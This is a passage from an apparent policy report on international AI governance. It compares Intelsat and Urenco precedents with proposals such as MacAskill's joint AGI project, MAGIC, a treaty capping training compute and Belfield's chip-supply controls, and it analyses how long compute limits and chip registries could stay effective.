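The more serious objection is that the chips will be American. Urenco let its members avoid American conditions because they could make their own centrifuges. The gigafactories will be in Europe and mostly under European law, but no European company makes comparable AI chips. The tender calls for a software stack under European control within four years of opening, but only encourages bidders to consider European chips for the expansion.

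Even so, a gigafactory is safer for Europe than leasing compute from an American company, which can cut off a customer within months or sooner. If the United States stopped exporting chips to Europe, those already installed would keep running, though they would gradually fall behind newer ones and the operator would have trouble replacing any that failed. Owning the chips therefore gives Europe more time to respond to a cutoff, much as a stock of uranium does for a utility.

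The EU has also tried to use its size as a buyer. The regulation lets EuroHPC JU negotiate framework contracts for AI processors that every operator may use. According to *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure "seamless access" to their hardware, as a follow-up to the EU's trade deal with the United States. But the whole programme's minimum of 600,000 H100-equivalents comes to about 240,000 Blackwell chips, or 1 per cent of the AI chips that JPMorgan expects manufacturers to ship in 2027, so losing a customer of this size would barely affect Nvidia.

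Europe's better source of leverage is probably the trade deal itself, in which the United States wants things unrelated to compute. Europe may need that leverage soon after the first gigafactories open, because a large gigafactory will need a second delivery of chips to grow from 40,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the United States could attach new conditions to that delivery.

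## Intelsat and proposals to ban frontier training outside a joint project

The EU lets its member states build AI clusters outside the gigafactory programme. Intelsat, the consortium behind the first worldwide network of communications satellites, at first did not allow its members to have separate systems. Some proposals for a joint AI project go further and would ban large training runs everywhere else. Such a ban might well restrain states, but most of the restraint would come from the ban and the inspections to enforce it, and little from joint ownership of the cluster.

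### Why Intelsat's members stayed inside

In 1962 the US Congress created COMSAT, a private company with three presidential appointees on its board of fifteen, to set up a global satellite system with other countries. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own the system, with COMSAT as its manager. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends early Intelsat as a model for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at essentially all economically useful mental work. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the world might prepare for such systems.

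Members' votes were based on their use of the system, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. Long domestic calls also counted, so calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico helped raise the American share to 60.1 per cent. A cap on new members' votes kept the American share from falling below 50.5 per cent, so the United States could always block a decision. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent on top of the American vote. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 per cent, so the United States had to win over some Europeans. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after sixty days, after which the Europeans alone could no longer block these decisions. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

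The 1964 terms were explicitly temporary. The United States got a quick deal on favourable terms by promising to renegotiate later. The agreement that took effect in February 1973 capped the US vote at 40 per cent and removed COMSAT as manager after a transition. It also replaced the ban on separate systems with a procedure for setting them up, although the United States had wanted to keep the ban.

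Article XIV of the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), in the United Nations Treaty Series, required a member that wanted its own satellites for international telephone or television traffic to consult Intelsat's assembly, in which each member state had one vote. The assembly considered whether the satellites would interfere with Intelsat's frequencies and orbits, and whether they would cause it "significant economic harm". For purely domestic satellites, only interference mattered. Either way, the member received a recommendation within six months and did not have to follow it.

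Intelsat nevertheless kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. The Soviet Union's rival system, Intersputnik, stayed tiny. Domestic systems began to compete in the 1970s, but regional ones such as Eutelsat and ArabSat only in the 1980s. The near-monopoly seems to have outlasted the strict rule by some years, so the rule cannot have been its main cause.

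A better explanation is that members had no practical alternative to Intelsat. In the early 1960s European governments considered threatening to set up a rival system, but realised their technology was not good enough. COMSAT, meanwhile, had ordered Intelsat's first satellite before the other founders signed. In the model at the start, P, the price of outside capacity, was close to prohibitive for Europe. Members also had money in Intelsat, so a large user that moved its calls to its own satellite would have taken revenue from a system it partly owned.

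Both reasons weakened. In the 1980s the United States, once the main defender of a single system, conditionally authorised separate ones, though it barred them from carrying traffic that connected to the public telephone network. In the 1990s fibre-optic cables took over much of the telephone traffic, which rules about separate satellites could not prevent. Because Intelsat had to charge all users the same rates, competition that forced prices down in rich countries also made it cut prices in poor countries, where it could otherwise have charged much more. Most developed countries stopped supporting the arrangement, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

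Intelsat's history did not test whether a consortium can prevent dangerous uses, because its rule protected a business and armed forces set up their own satellite systems. The exclusivity clause in the Treaty of Almelo is similarly limited, covering only commercial centrifuges.

### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

In January 2026 Forethought published *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a detailed plan for a joint project by the philosopher William MacAskill. He calls the plan work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

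The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries that follow the project's rules, whether or not they join. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would get no votes.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5 per cent, which is enough to meet the voting requirement alone. The founders could then block a major decision only by withholding their agreement, which would take four of the nine.

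The protections against the host are more original. Half of the project's computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt each finished model and divide it among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree before anyone could decrypt it. These measures would raise M, what a host loses by misusing the shared facility, more directly than a board seat does, because if the host seized the machines, the other owners could shut them down instead of only protesting.

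Under a separate rule, members could train a model outside the project with more than 10^27 operations only if the project approved and could check that the model would not be able to automate much of AI research. Non-members that respected the same limit would get cheap access to the project's models, a share of its profits and a promise that nobody would use AI against their sovereignty. Countries that did not would lose all AI-related trade. The right to buy advanced chips would be a benefit of membership, so control of the chip supply would help with enforcement.

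MacAskill's list of major decisions does not include approving training runs outside the project or changing the threshold, so the United States, with 52 per cent of the votes, could apparently approve its own companies' runs and refuse everyone else's. The ban would then bind the other eight founders but not the United States.

MacAskill expects most of the benefit to come from at least a temporary monopoly on developing AGI and from a check on the leading country, which might otherwise slide into dictatorship. The ban would create the monopoly, which would give the project time to slow down at dangerous moments. Voting rules, divided models and kill switches would provide the check. His draft treaty is specific about these measures but hardly explains how anyone would detect a forbidden training run.

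### Bans with one facility or none

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) built an earlier proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, around a single, very secure facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It might be in a neutral country such as Singapore. Signatories would prohibit training runs above a certain size everywhere else and require cloud companies to prevent them. The suggested threshold was 10^24 operations. Hausenloy et al. thought this would need no new monitoring within a country, because cloud companies already track their customers' computing use. They did not discuss whether governments would agree to any of these measures.

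The 2023 proposal also suggested a lower threshold, above which national authorities would oversee and audit training runs. Miotti (*Taking control*, 2025) keeps the 10^24 limit and the two tiers, but proposes that MAGIC, or a regulator it certifies, supervise runs between the thresholds. MAGIC would also maintain an emergency system for halting training runs or withdrawing models anywhere. Officials would practise using it and measure how long a shutdown takes.

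*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most developed draft treaty, which does not include a shared cluster. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction. Their treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Anyone planning a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would have to hand over the code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list.

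Any set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Governments would have 120 days to find these chips and register them. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller sets might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely.

| Arrangement | Limit on outside activity | How others would find a breach | What members own together |
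|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964 | No separate satellite systems | Satellites are hard to hide | The satellites |
| Intelsat, 1973 | Consultation first, with a non-binding recommendation | The same | The satellites |
| MAGIC | No training above 10^24 operations | Cloud companies, tracking of chips | One research facility |
| Scher and colleagues | No training above 10^24, approval needed above 10^22 | Inspectors, registers, intelligence services, whistleblowers | Nothing |
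| MacAskill | Approval needed above 10^27 | Oversight, with few details | Data centres and models |

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China joint control of thousands of data centres without ownership of any of them. Each could veto a training run in the other's territory. No member of Urenco or Eurodif has ever had that power over another member's own plants. States can therefore have joint control without joint ownership, provided they accept inspectors.

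### What a shared cluster adds to a ban

A ban on frontier training outside the project depends on whether inspectors can find large training runs and governments will punish those responsible, regardless of who owns the permitted cluster or what voting rules the project uses. In the model, the ban affects q, the chance of discovery, and L, the loss that follows. It also raises P if chip owners refuse to serve forbidden runs. Joint ownership does not directly change q, L or P.

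Yet a shared cluster could make the ban easier to maintain. A state that gets good models from the joint project gains less from training its own, so G, its gain from breaking the rule, falls. It also has more to lose, because its partners can cut off its access to those models. MacAskill would extend part of this arrangement to non-members, whose access and profits would depend on respecting the limit. How much this helps depends on the quality of the project's models and on whether the member trusts its partners to keep sharing them. G does not fall for a government that wants a model its partners would not build.

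The joint cluster also settles who may carry out the training runs that the ban forbids to everyone else. If only one country could carry them out, the others would be enforcing its monopoly and would have good reason to refuse. Shared control makes the ban more acceptable, which may be its main contribution. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues avoids the problem by banning such runs for everyone, although they mention a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for relaxing the ban later.

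A joint project can also undermine the ban on training outside it. Hausenloy and colleagues note that MAGIC's researchers might find ways to get the same capability from smaller models. If those methods leaked, outsiders could use them to make larger models much more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose vetting research before sharing it, even with scientists from signatory countries. The ban's effectiveness would then depend partly on the project's secrecy, and involving nine or more governments increases the number of people who could leak its methods.

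Ownership itself would keep others from training if the project held so many chips that too few remained for anyone else. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes how the US government might use the Defense Production Act to direct so much compute to its own project that frontier training elsewhere became impossible without a formal ban. It is disputed whether the Act would allow this in practice. An international project would find it harder still. By the calculation given earlier, a run of 10^27 operations over 100 days needs only 1.5 per cent of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, so the project would have had to control more than 98 per cent of them to prevent such a run.

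### How long a compute limit lasts

A limit on training operations restricts what a model can do only while capable models need more operations than the limit allows. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen threefold each year. That figure is an average, and progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven.

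The next table applies the threefold rate to a run that needs 10^27 operations today. Like the earlier calculation, it assumes 100 days of training and the rent for an H200 in late November 2026. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' judgement of how easily governments could find a data centre of roughly that size.

| Years from now | Operations for the same capability | H100s needed | Rent | Could governments find it? |
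|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 293,000 | $4.6 billion | Yes, easily |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 98,000 | $1.5 billion | Yes, easily |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 11,000 | $170 million | Probably |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 1,200 | $19 million | Unclear |
| 8 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 45 | $0.7 million | Very difficult |

If this trend continues, inspectors could be fairly confident for three or four years of finding a cluster capable of matching today's largest training runs. A centrifuge plant that can enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year is already small enough to hide, but the enrichment work needed for a bomb does not shrink every year as the required cluster does.

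Developments in 2025 support the general picture, though they do not measure the rate. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10^24 operations, and Scher and colleagues still considered it close to the state of the art in August. MacAskill's limit would permit a run more than 300 times as large without approval. MAGIC, published in 2023, relied on an estimate that fewer than 100 organisations worldwide, and probably about 30, could assemble enough chips for the most advanced models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above MAGIC's threshold of 10^24 operations. At November 2026 rental prices, a run of that size costs about $4.6 million, which many universities and companies could afford.

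*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) drew the same conclusion about a treaty between the NATO countries and China. Even a cap on training compute below what developers commonly use would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models.

Efficiency might also improve much faster. MacAskill considers a scenario in which AI automates AI research and efficiency rises by a factor of 100,000 within a year. A capability that now takes 10^27 operations to train would then take 10^22, which 16 H100s could perform in about a week. A fixed compute limit would be useless within months. The breakthrough would presumably come first inside the joint project, which has the most compute, and the ban's effectiveness would then depend on whether the project could keep its methods secret.

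### Training spread over several sites

A developer could also try to stay below an inspection limit by dividing a training run among many small sites. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues addresses this by treating chips as a single cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections to each other or work together on one job. It also limits the total memory of an unmonitored set of chips, because more memory would make illicit training across separate sites easier.

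These definitions make spreading a run illegal, but inspectors still have to discover it. A run of 10^24 operations in 100 days needs about 293 H100s. Nineteen sets of 16 would be enough if the connections between them didn't slow the run, and 37 if they halved its speed. The chips would cost roughly $10 million to $20 million. Each set would be legal by itself and about as easy to hide as any other small server room. Spreading a run helps less against a higher limit. A run of 10^27 operations would take thirty data centres even if each held 10,000 H100s, which is near the smallest size that intelligence services could probably still locate.

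Training one model across distant sites is difficult because the chips must exchange results constantly, and slow connections leave them waiting. SpaceX's reported trouble in linking Colossus 1 with its other data centres suggests that even a rich company with large sites could find this hard in 2026. But SpaceX also had mismatched chips, and its experience is weak evidence about methods designed to need less communication. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that a treaty might have to prohibit research on decentralised training because it would endanger the whole verification system. If so, inspectors cannot count on slow connections to prevent decentralised training for long.

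### Lower limits, bans on research and a head start

The usual response to better algorithms is to lower the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted MAGIC to lower it over time, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre, would give a similar power to an international agency modelled on the IAEA. A limit that starts at MacAskill's 10^27 and falls threefold each year reaches 10^24 in a little over six years, so the mildest of these plans would turn into the strictest. At the same rate, the inspection limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below one H100 within three years. Scher and colleagues accept that inspectors would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which might be impossible and which they consider morally undesirable.

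They therefore propose to restrict the research itself. Governments would prohibit work that advances general AI capabilities and check compliance by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. They believe this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* likewise cites the small number of experts, as well as the compute that researchers need to test ideas. It also predicts that AI will automate much of the research. That would leave fewer people to interview, though automated researchers would need chips that inspectors could monitor.

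A research ban might considerably slow the fall in compute needs, but ideas are harder to contain than chips. Inspectors cannot recall an efficient method once someone has published it, just as nobody could undo the theft of Urenco's designs in the 1970s. The ban would also intrude on far more people than a limit that affects only a few dozen data centres.

Another reply is that outsiders can keep improving as long as the joint project stays ahead. If the project's largest run is ten times the size of anyone else's, and efficiency improves threefold each year for everyone, outsiders need about two years to match that run. If it is three times as large, they need one year. Such a lead suits MacAskill's aim of giving the project room to pause, but it does not permanently prevent a member from acquiring a particular dangerous capability.

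Members may also leave, and Finke recommends requiring only four months' notice because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took that long. Signatories could then withdraw in time to stay ahead if an outsider suddenly started building. But the short notice would also help a member that wanted to leave for its own reasons. If it had the chips and started building on the day it gave notice, it could have a cluster ready when its obligations ended and finish a training run of 10^27 operations about 100 days later. The other members would have about seven months from its notice to change its mind. Leaving Urenco's treaty takes a year's notice, and replacing an enrichment plant takes several more years.

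### Shares in a company, or national law

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed an alternative with no treaty organisation and no ban on outside training. In his "open global investment" model, one or more ordinary companies develop AGI, and people, funds and governments worldwide buy their shares. A single foreign country might own up to 20 per cent. The host government, presumably the United States, would regulate the companies and could stop dangerous models, but would promise not to nationalise them or force foreigners to sell.

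Bostrom trusts property rights more than new institutions because powerful people everywhere already depend on property rights. He also thinks the plan has a realistic chance, since AI companies already raise money from international investors. To make seizure harder, the company could place data centres in several countries. Those countries could take over the data centres as a last resort if the company's host country broke its promises.

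Shares of this kind restrain a foreign government only by giving it less reason to compete. Bostrom concedes that a rival such as China might pursue its own project even if it had invested heavily in the American one. Iran's 10% stake in Eurodif is a discouraging precedent, since the host kept the money and Iran built its own plants. But by then Iran was earning very little from its stake. A large stake in the world's leading AI company might be valuable enough that a government would hesitate to risk it, provided it believed the host would honour the shares in a crisis.

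Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would rely on national law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines American legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators working inside the companies. Under this legislation, the government could block risky training, and developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

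Anthropic has adopted some of this voluntarily. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on more capable ones, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). It has also postponed the main training of its next model until at least January. The waiting period could grow, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

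Congress may set a different standard. As early as September, senators were negotiating a bill that would override state laws and let Washington block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Amodei wants states to remain free to impose stricter rules in most areas. The threshold for government action could also be high. A confidential Anthropic draft from October would have let the government block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Outside Anthropic, Amodei's latest proposals met a chilly reception, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

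A rule based on risk would stay useful longer than a threshold set at a fixed number of operations, because a dangerous model is dangerous however little compute its training took. But evaluators can judge only the developers they know about, so the rule would work better for a handful of large companies than for an unknown group renting a few thousand chips. Since American companies own about three quarters of the world's AI compute, an American law could cover much of the world's frontier training without negotiation with allies.

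It could not stop a government that trains models on its own chips at home, which is why Amodei also wants coordination with China and continued export controls. Other countries would have no vote on which training runs Washington blocks. In MacAskill's project they could hold up to 48 per cent of the votes, but on ordinary decisions the United States could outvote all of them combined.

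## Proposals to make advanced chips the controlled input

In MacAskill's plan, countries that join the project gain the right to buy advanced chips. Haydn Belfield, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, bases a system of controls on a similar idea in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). He suggests that only countries that accept outside checks on their AI developers should be able to import the best chips.

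His argument is the main challenge to the usual contrast between scarce enrichment and abundant compute. Dozens of companies rent out compute, but nearly all of them depend on chips from the same few factories. If the firms and governments behind those factories attached conditions to every chip, the number of companies renting out compute would matter much less. On this view, the things needed to build a computing facility are now scarce, rather than the facility itself.

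### How few firms make an AI chip

Belfield relies on a 2019 count that found between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, meaning goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which Belfield co-wrote, adds that sellers can keep a physical chip from a buyer much more easily than anyone can restrict data, algorithms or trained models.

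An AI chip starts as a design, which a fabrication plant prints onto silicon wafers with lithography machines. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, which has a very short wavelength. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed the processor data fast enough to keep it busy. Packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit.

The table lists the main suppliers outside China as of 2025. Entering any of these stages takes years, so the 2026 counts are probably much the same.

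| Stage | Suppliers of the most advanced products | Home | When buyers would feel a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | One: ASML | Netherlands | After years, since factories keep their existing machines |
| Fabrication | Three: TSMC, well ahead of Samsung and Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | After months |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea, United States | After months |
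| Packaging | TSMC, and a few others such as ASE, Amkor, Intel and Samsung | Taiwan, United States, South Korea | After months |
| Chip design | Nvidia and AMD, and cloud companies such as Google and Amazon that design their own | United States | At the next delivery |

Four companies hold almost all uranium enrichment capacity, but many firms make the materials and parts for centrifuges, so a state that cannot buy enrichment can try to build its own plant. AI compute is nearly the reverse. A state that cannot rent it can try to buy chips, but without them it would have to reproduce an industry that took several countries decades to build.

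The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because it compares every item on the nuclear list with only some stages of chip production. Design and packaging have more than three suppliers. Counting makers also ignores substitutes. Chinese factories have never had ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, but they use older machines to make Huawei's 910C, which is not much slower than an H100. ASML's monopoly has probably reduced the number of good chips China can make and raised their cost, but it has not kept China from making them.

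### From a chip registry to conditional supply

Belfield calls his proposal the Secure Chips Agreement and models it on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars members from exporting nuclear material to non-nuclear states that lack safeguards. An International AI Agency would play the role that the IAEA plays for the treaty. Its safeguards would be rules for how governments supervise their AI developers, covering such things as risk assessments before frontier training runs, security standards and independent model tests. The agency would also check whether governments apply these rules.

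The agreement would begin with a registry that gave every advanced chip a unique number. Makers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer until the chip was scrapped. Belfield thought reports from six companies would be enough to start with: Nvidia, TSMC, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That was more plausible in 2024 than it is now, because customers other than the hyperscalers account for nearly half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. A registry that followed chips after their first sale would therefore need reports from dozens of other companies.

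The next phase adds a chain of custody. The last registered holder of a missing chip is responsible for it, which gives each company a reason to check its customers. Auditors inspect a random sample of chips. Belfield expects a sample to be enough because a frontier training run needs so many chips.

A rough calculation supports him. Suppose that smugglers divert the 293,000 chips needed to complete a run of 10^27 operations in 100 days, and that the registry lists 20 million. The missing chips are then about 1.5 per cent of the total, and an auditor who checks n of them at random will discover at least one gap with a probability of

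1 − (1 − 0.015)^n.

With 200 checks, the chance of success is 95 per cent. It falls to 3 per cent if only 3,000 chips are missing. Random audits therefore work best against large-scale diversion, provided that auditors can visit any location listed in the registry and can recognise fake chips.

Checks on who owns chips and where they are do not detect misuse by a registered owner. If a member trains a forbidden model in its own declared data centre, every chip will be where it should be. Detecting this requires knowing how the chips are used, so Belfield also wants usage reports and inspections of data centres.

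In the third phase, governments would require security features in the chips. One would check a chip's location by having a trusted server send it a coded challenge and time the response. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. A chip diverted from Europe to China would respond tens of milliseconds late. Belfield gives the delay as a few microseconds, which would be much harder to measure.

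Another feature would limit how fast chips can exchange data, so that nobody could join many of them into a large training cluster. Suppliers could sell these limited chips to countries they do not fully trust. With remote enforcement, a chip would need a regularly renewed certificate and would slow down or stop without it. With multiparty control, the chips would begin a frontier training run only after every designated party had approved it.

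Remote enforcement and multiparty control would change a consortium's position more than anything else in the proposal. An ordinary seller loses most of its power over a chip on delivery, but a seller that issues certificates could still switch the chip off years later. Multiparty control would give each owner of a shared cluster a technical veto. In the model at the start, these features would raise M, the cost of misusing the shared facility. If chips elsewhere had the same controls, P, the price of outside capacity, would rise too. But both features need years of engineering, and buyers would have to trust whoever held the keys. A government that feared a cutoff might prefer slower chips without these controls.

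Only the fourth phase makes supply depend on safeguards. Members of the agreement would refuse large quantities of advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant, and would reconsider if the state began to comply. Belfield points out that governments can decide on this phase later, because the earlier phases also help to enforce ordinary export controls.

China could in theory benefit from Belfield's agreement, because it would let a state earn access to chips by accepting checks, whereas the present controls depend on the customer's nationality. However, Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies without China, partly because of fears of espionage. China would then have to accept inspections by a body run by its rivals, and it's hard to imagine Beijing doing so for chips that it already partly keeps out.

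### An allied project that gets the newest chips first

Belfield's other main proposal is a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading AI and chip companies. Its members would pay for frontier clusters and train models together. He prefers the F-35 fighter programme to CERN as a precedent, because frontier AI has military uses. In the F-35 programme, allies share the costs under American leadership and get different levels of access.

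The project would first commit to buying the next generation of chips, since other customers would already have ordered the current one. It would then build a pilot cluster and train a model on it. If that went well, it would repeat the process with each new generation, every one or two years.

Members could use the model through a central service, or licensed companies and agencies in each country could receive a copy. Belfield compares such a copy to low-enriched uranium that a central plant ships to power stations. He accepts that monitors would have to watch for copying and for further training that gave the model dangerous abilities.

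The project would absorb its competitors through priority access to chips rather than a ban. Chipmakers would sell it the newest chips first, and eventually might sell them to nobody else for a specified period. Once the project moved on to the next generation, it would pass the older chips to licensed users in member states. Private developers could join the project, build smaller models or adapt its models. Belfield acknowledges that this might reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one, and that such a concentration of power would need strong oversight by Congress and the courts.

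Limiting outsiders to the previous generation of chips would make their training more expensive. Epoch AI counts one Blackwell chip as about 2.5 H100s, so an outsider limited to H100s would have needed about two and a half times as many chips for the same work. That is a serious handicap in a race to train the largest model, but it would not stop a rich company or government that wanted a model of a particular size and could afford the extra cost.

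Exclusive sales would also be very expensive. At the rate of the October 2026 quarter, Nvidia's data-centre customers spend about $430 billion a year. A project that became the only buyer would have to replace most of that spending or compensate Nvidia for losing it. Preferential access for one large cluster would cost far less, but other buyers would still get most new chips.

Belfield compares the allied project with a private one and a purely national one. He ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. The low ranking for feasibility looks right, and only partly because of the budget.

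### Who would hold the leverage

A condition on chips works only if everyone who can supply them applies it, as the sellers of enrichment did. The leverage would belong to the supplier states and their firms acting together. Belfield counts five such states: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Owning a cluster does not give a group of governments this leverage. If none of them controls a stage of the supply chain, they are customers, and a member they expel can order chips from the same companies as before.

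A consortium that included the suppliers could cut off an expelled member's future chips as well as its access to the shared cluster, so both L, the loss from expulsion, and P would be high. MacAskill's choice of founders fits this logic. Five of his nine, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence closely. The other four all have companies that the chip industry would struggle to replace. The Netherlands has ASML, Germany makes the optics for ASML's machines, South Korea leads in high-bandwidth memory, and Japan supplies materials and production equipment.

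Taiwan is not among the founders, although its company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Including Taiwan would provoke China, and few governments recognise it as a state. But if Taiwan is left out, then to carry out their most important threat the founders would depend on a government that has no vote. Belfield includes Taiwan among the possible partners in his project.

A supplier state may also have more influence than its shares give it. The Netherlands would have only a small vote in MacAskill's project, but the Dutch government would decide whether to license ASML's exports, however the board voted.

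That influence varies with a state's place in the supply chain. If Washington stopped Nvidia's exports, customers would be affected at the next delivery, whereas if the Netherlands stopped ASML's, TSMC could keep making chips for years with the machines it has, and the eventual shortage would also hurt Europe. Washington's export rules also cover some foreign equipment made with American technology, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Even an important supplier such as Japan can depend heavily on American chips. Its Noetra project, which is developing models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips.

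Brookings advises Europe, Japan and South Korea not to use their positions in the supply chain to apply pressure, because that would invite a confrontation. It expects Washington to react even if they pursue independence carefully, perhaps by adding licence conditions for chips or using its security relationships. Belfield thinks the allies could at least threaten to build their own project, with Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from countries such as Canada and France. He concedes that this is a second-best option, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence.

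### American control of the allied project

Belfield expects the American government to make the decisions in his project. The other partners would be notified or consulted rather than given votes, because votes could lead to gridlock or leave the United States in a minority. The clusters would be on American soil, guarded by American security agencies. The partners would have much less protection against their host than under MacAskill's plan, which would put half of the computing capacity in other countries.

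The allies' main safeguard would be their freedom to leave, which Belfield argues would force the United States to keep most of them more or less satisfied. But this conflicts with his plan for absorbing other projects. Once chipmakers sold their newest products only to the project, a country that left would have nowhere else to buy them. Canada or Australia could therefore hardly threaten to leave, but Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands still could, because the project would need their factories and machines.

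The US government recently restricted allies' access to AI. According to Brookings, it issued an export-control directive in June 2026 ordering Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. An ally that had given up its own frontier projects would have reason to worry that this could happen again.

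Belfield also admits that critics could attack a chip agreement, as they have the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for unfairly dividing states into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not. Large buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it. If China eventually had chips to spare, they could buy from it instead, as Western Europe bought enrichment from the Soviet Union in the 1970s.

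### Old chips, custom chips and reluctant sellers

Belfield assumes that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations make them obsolete within years or even months. But older chips have stayed in demand. In late November 2026, customers were still renting H200s, although a B200 could do the same work for a little over half the price.

Installed chips lose their value for competing at the frontier. Suppose a state has 293,000 H100s, enough for a run of 10^27 operations in 100 days, and suppliers then cut it off. If the largest runs grow four to five times a year, the state's best run will be only 4 to 6 per cent of their size after two years. But if training efficiency improves threefold a year, the same chips will by then produce a model that would have taken 9 × 10^27 operations at the start. Withholding new chips can therefore keep a state behind the leaders without preventing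 it from developing a particular dangerous capability.

Adding remote enforcement to new chips would not affect chips already in use. If the world's stock doubled in both 2026 and 2027, from 20 million H100-equivalents, about 80 million would be in use before the first chips with remote enforcement went on sale in 2028. That is about 270 times the number needed for a training run of 10^27 operations. Some of these chips would fail each year, and most would belong to companies that obey the law, but a state that wanted to avoid the new controls could still buy some second-hand.

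Controls on Nvidia alone would miss a lot of compute, including most of Google's, which runs on custom chips. But companies such as Google and Amazon still rely on outside factories for fabrication and memory, so a condition imposed on those factories would cover custom chips too. Conditions on exports would not affect chips that an American company designs for its own data centres in the United States, and only American law could restrict what the company trains on them.

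Chinese chips need neither ASML's newest machines nor TSMC, so they fall outside the system. In 2024 Belfield thought Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades away. Huawei's planned output for 2026 would in principle be enough for a frontier training run. But China can use all of it at home and has little reason yet to supply anyone else's forbidden project.

Sellers would also lose revenue. Having few suppliers helps, because Nvidia has less reason than a machine-tool maker to fear that a customer it refuses will buy from a competitor. But a near-monopolist bears most of the loss itself and has plenty of money for lobbying. Nvidia gave up its licensed sales to China when they were a tiny part of its revenue. National AI projects account for a much larger part, so excluding many of those customers until their governments passed new laws would cost Nvidia much more, and it would presumably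 fight such a rule.

### Pax Silica

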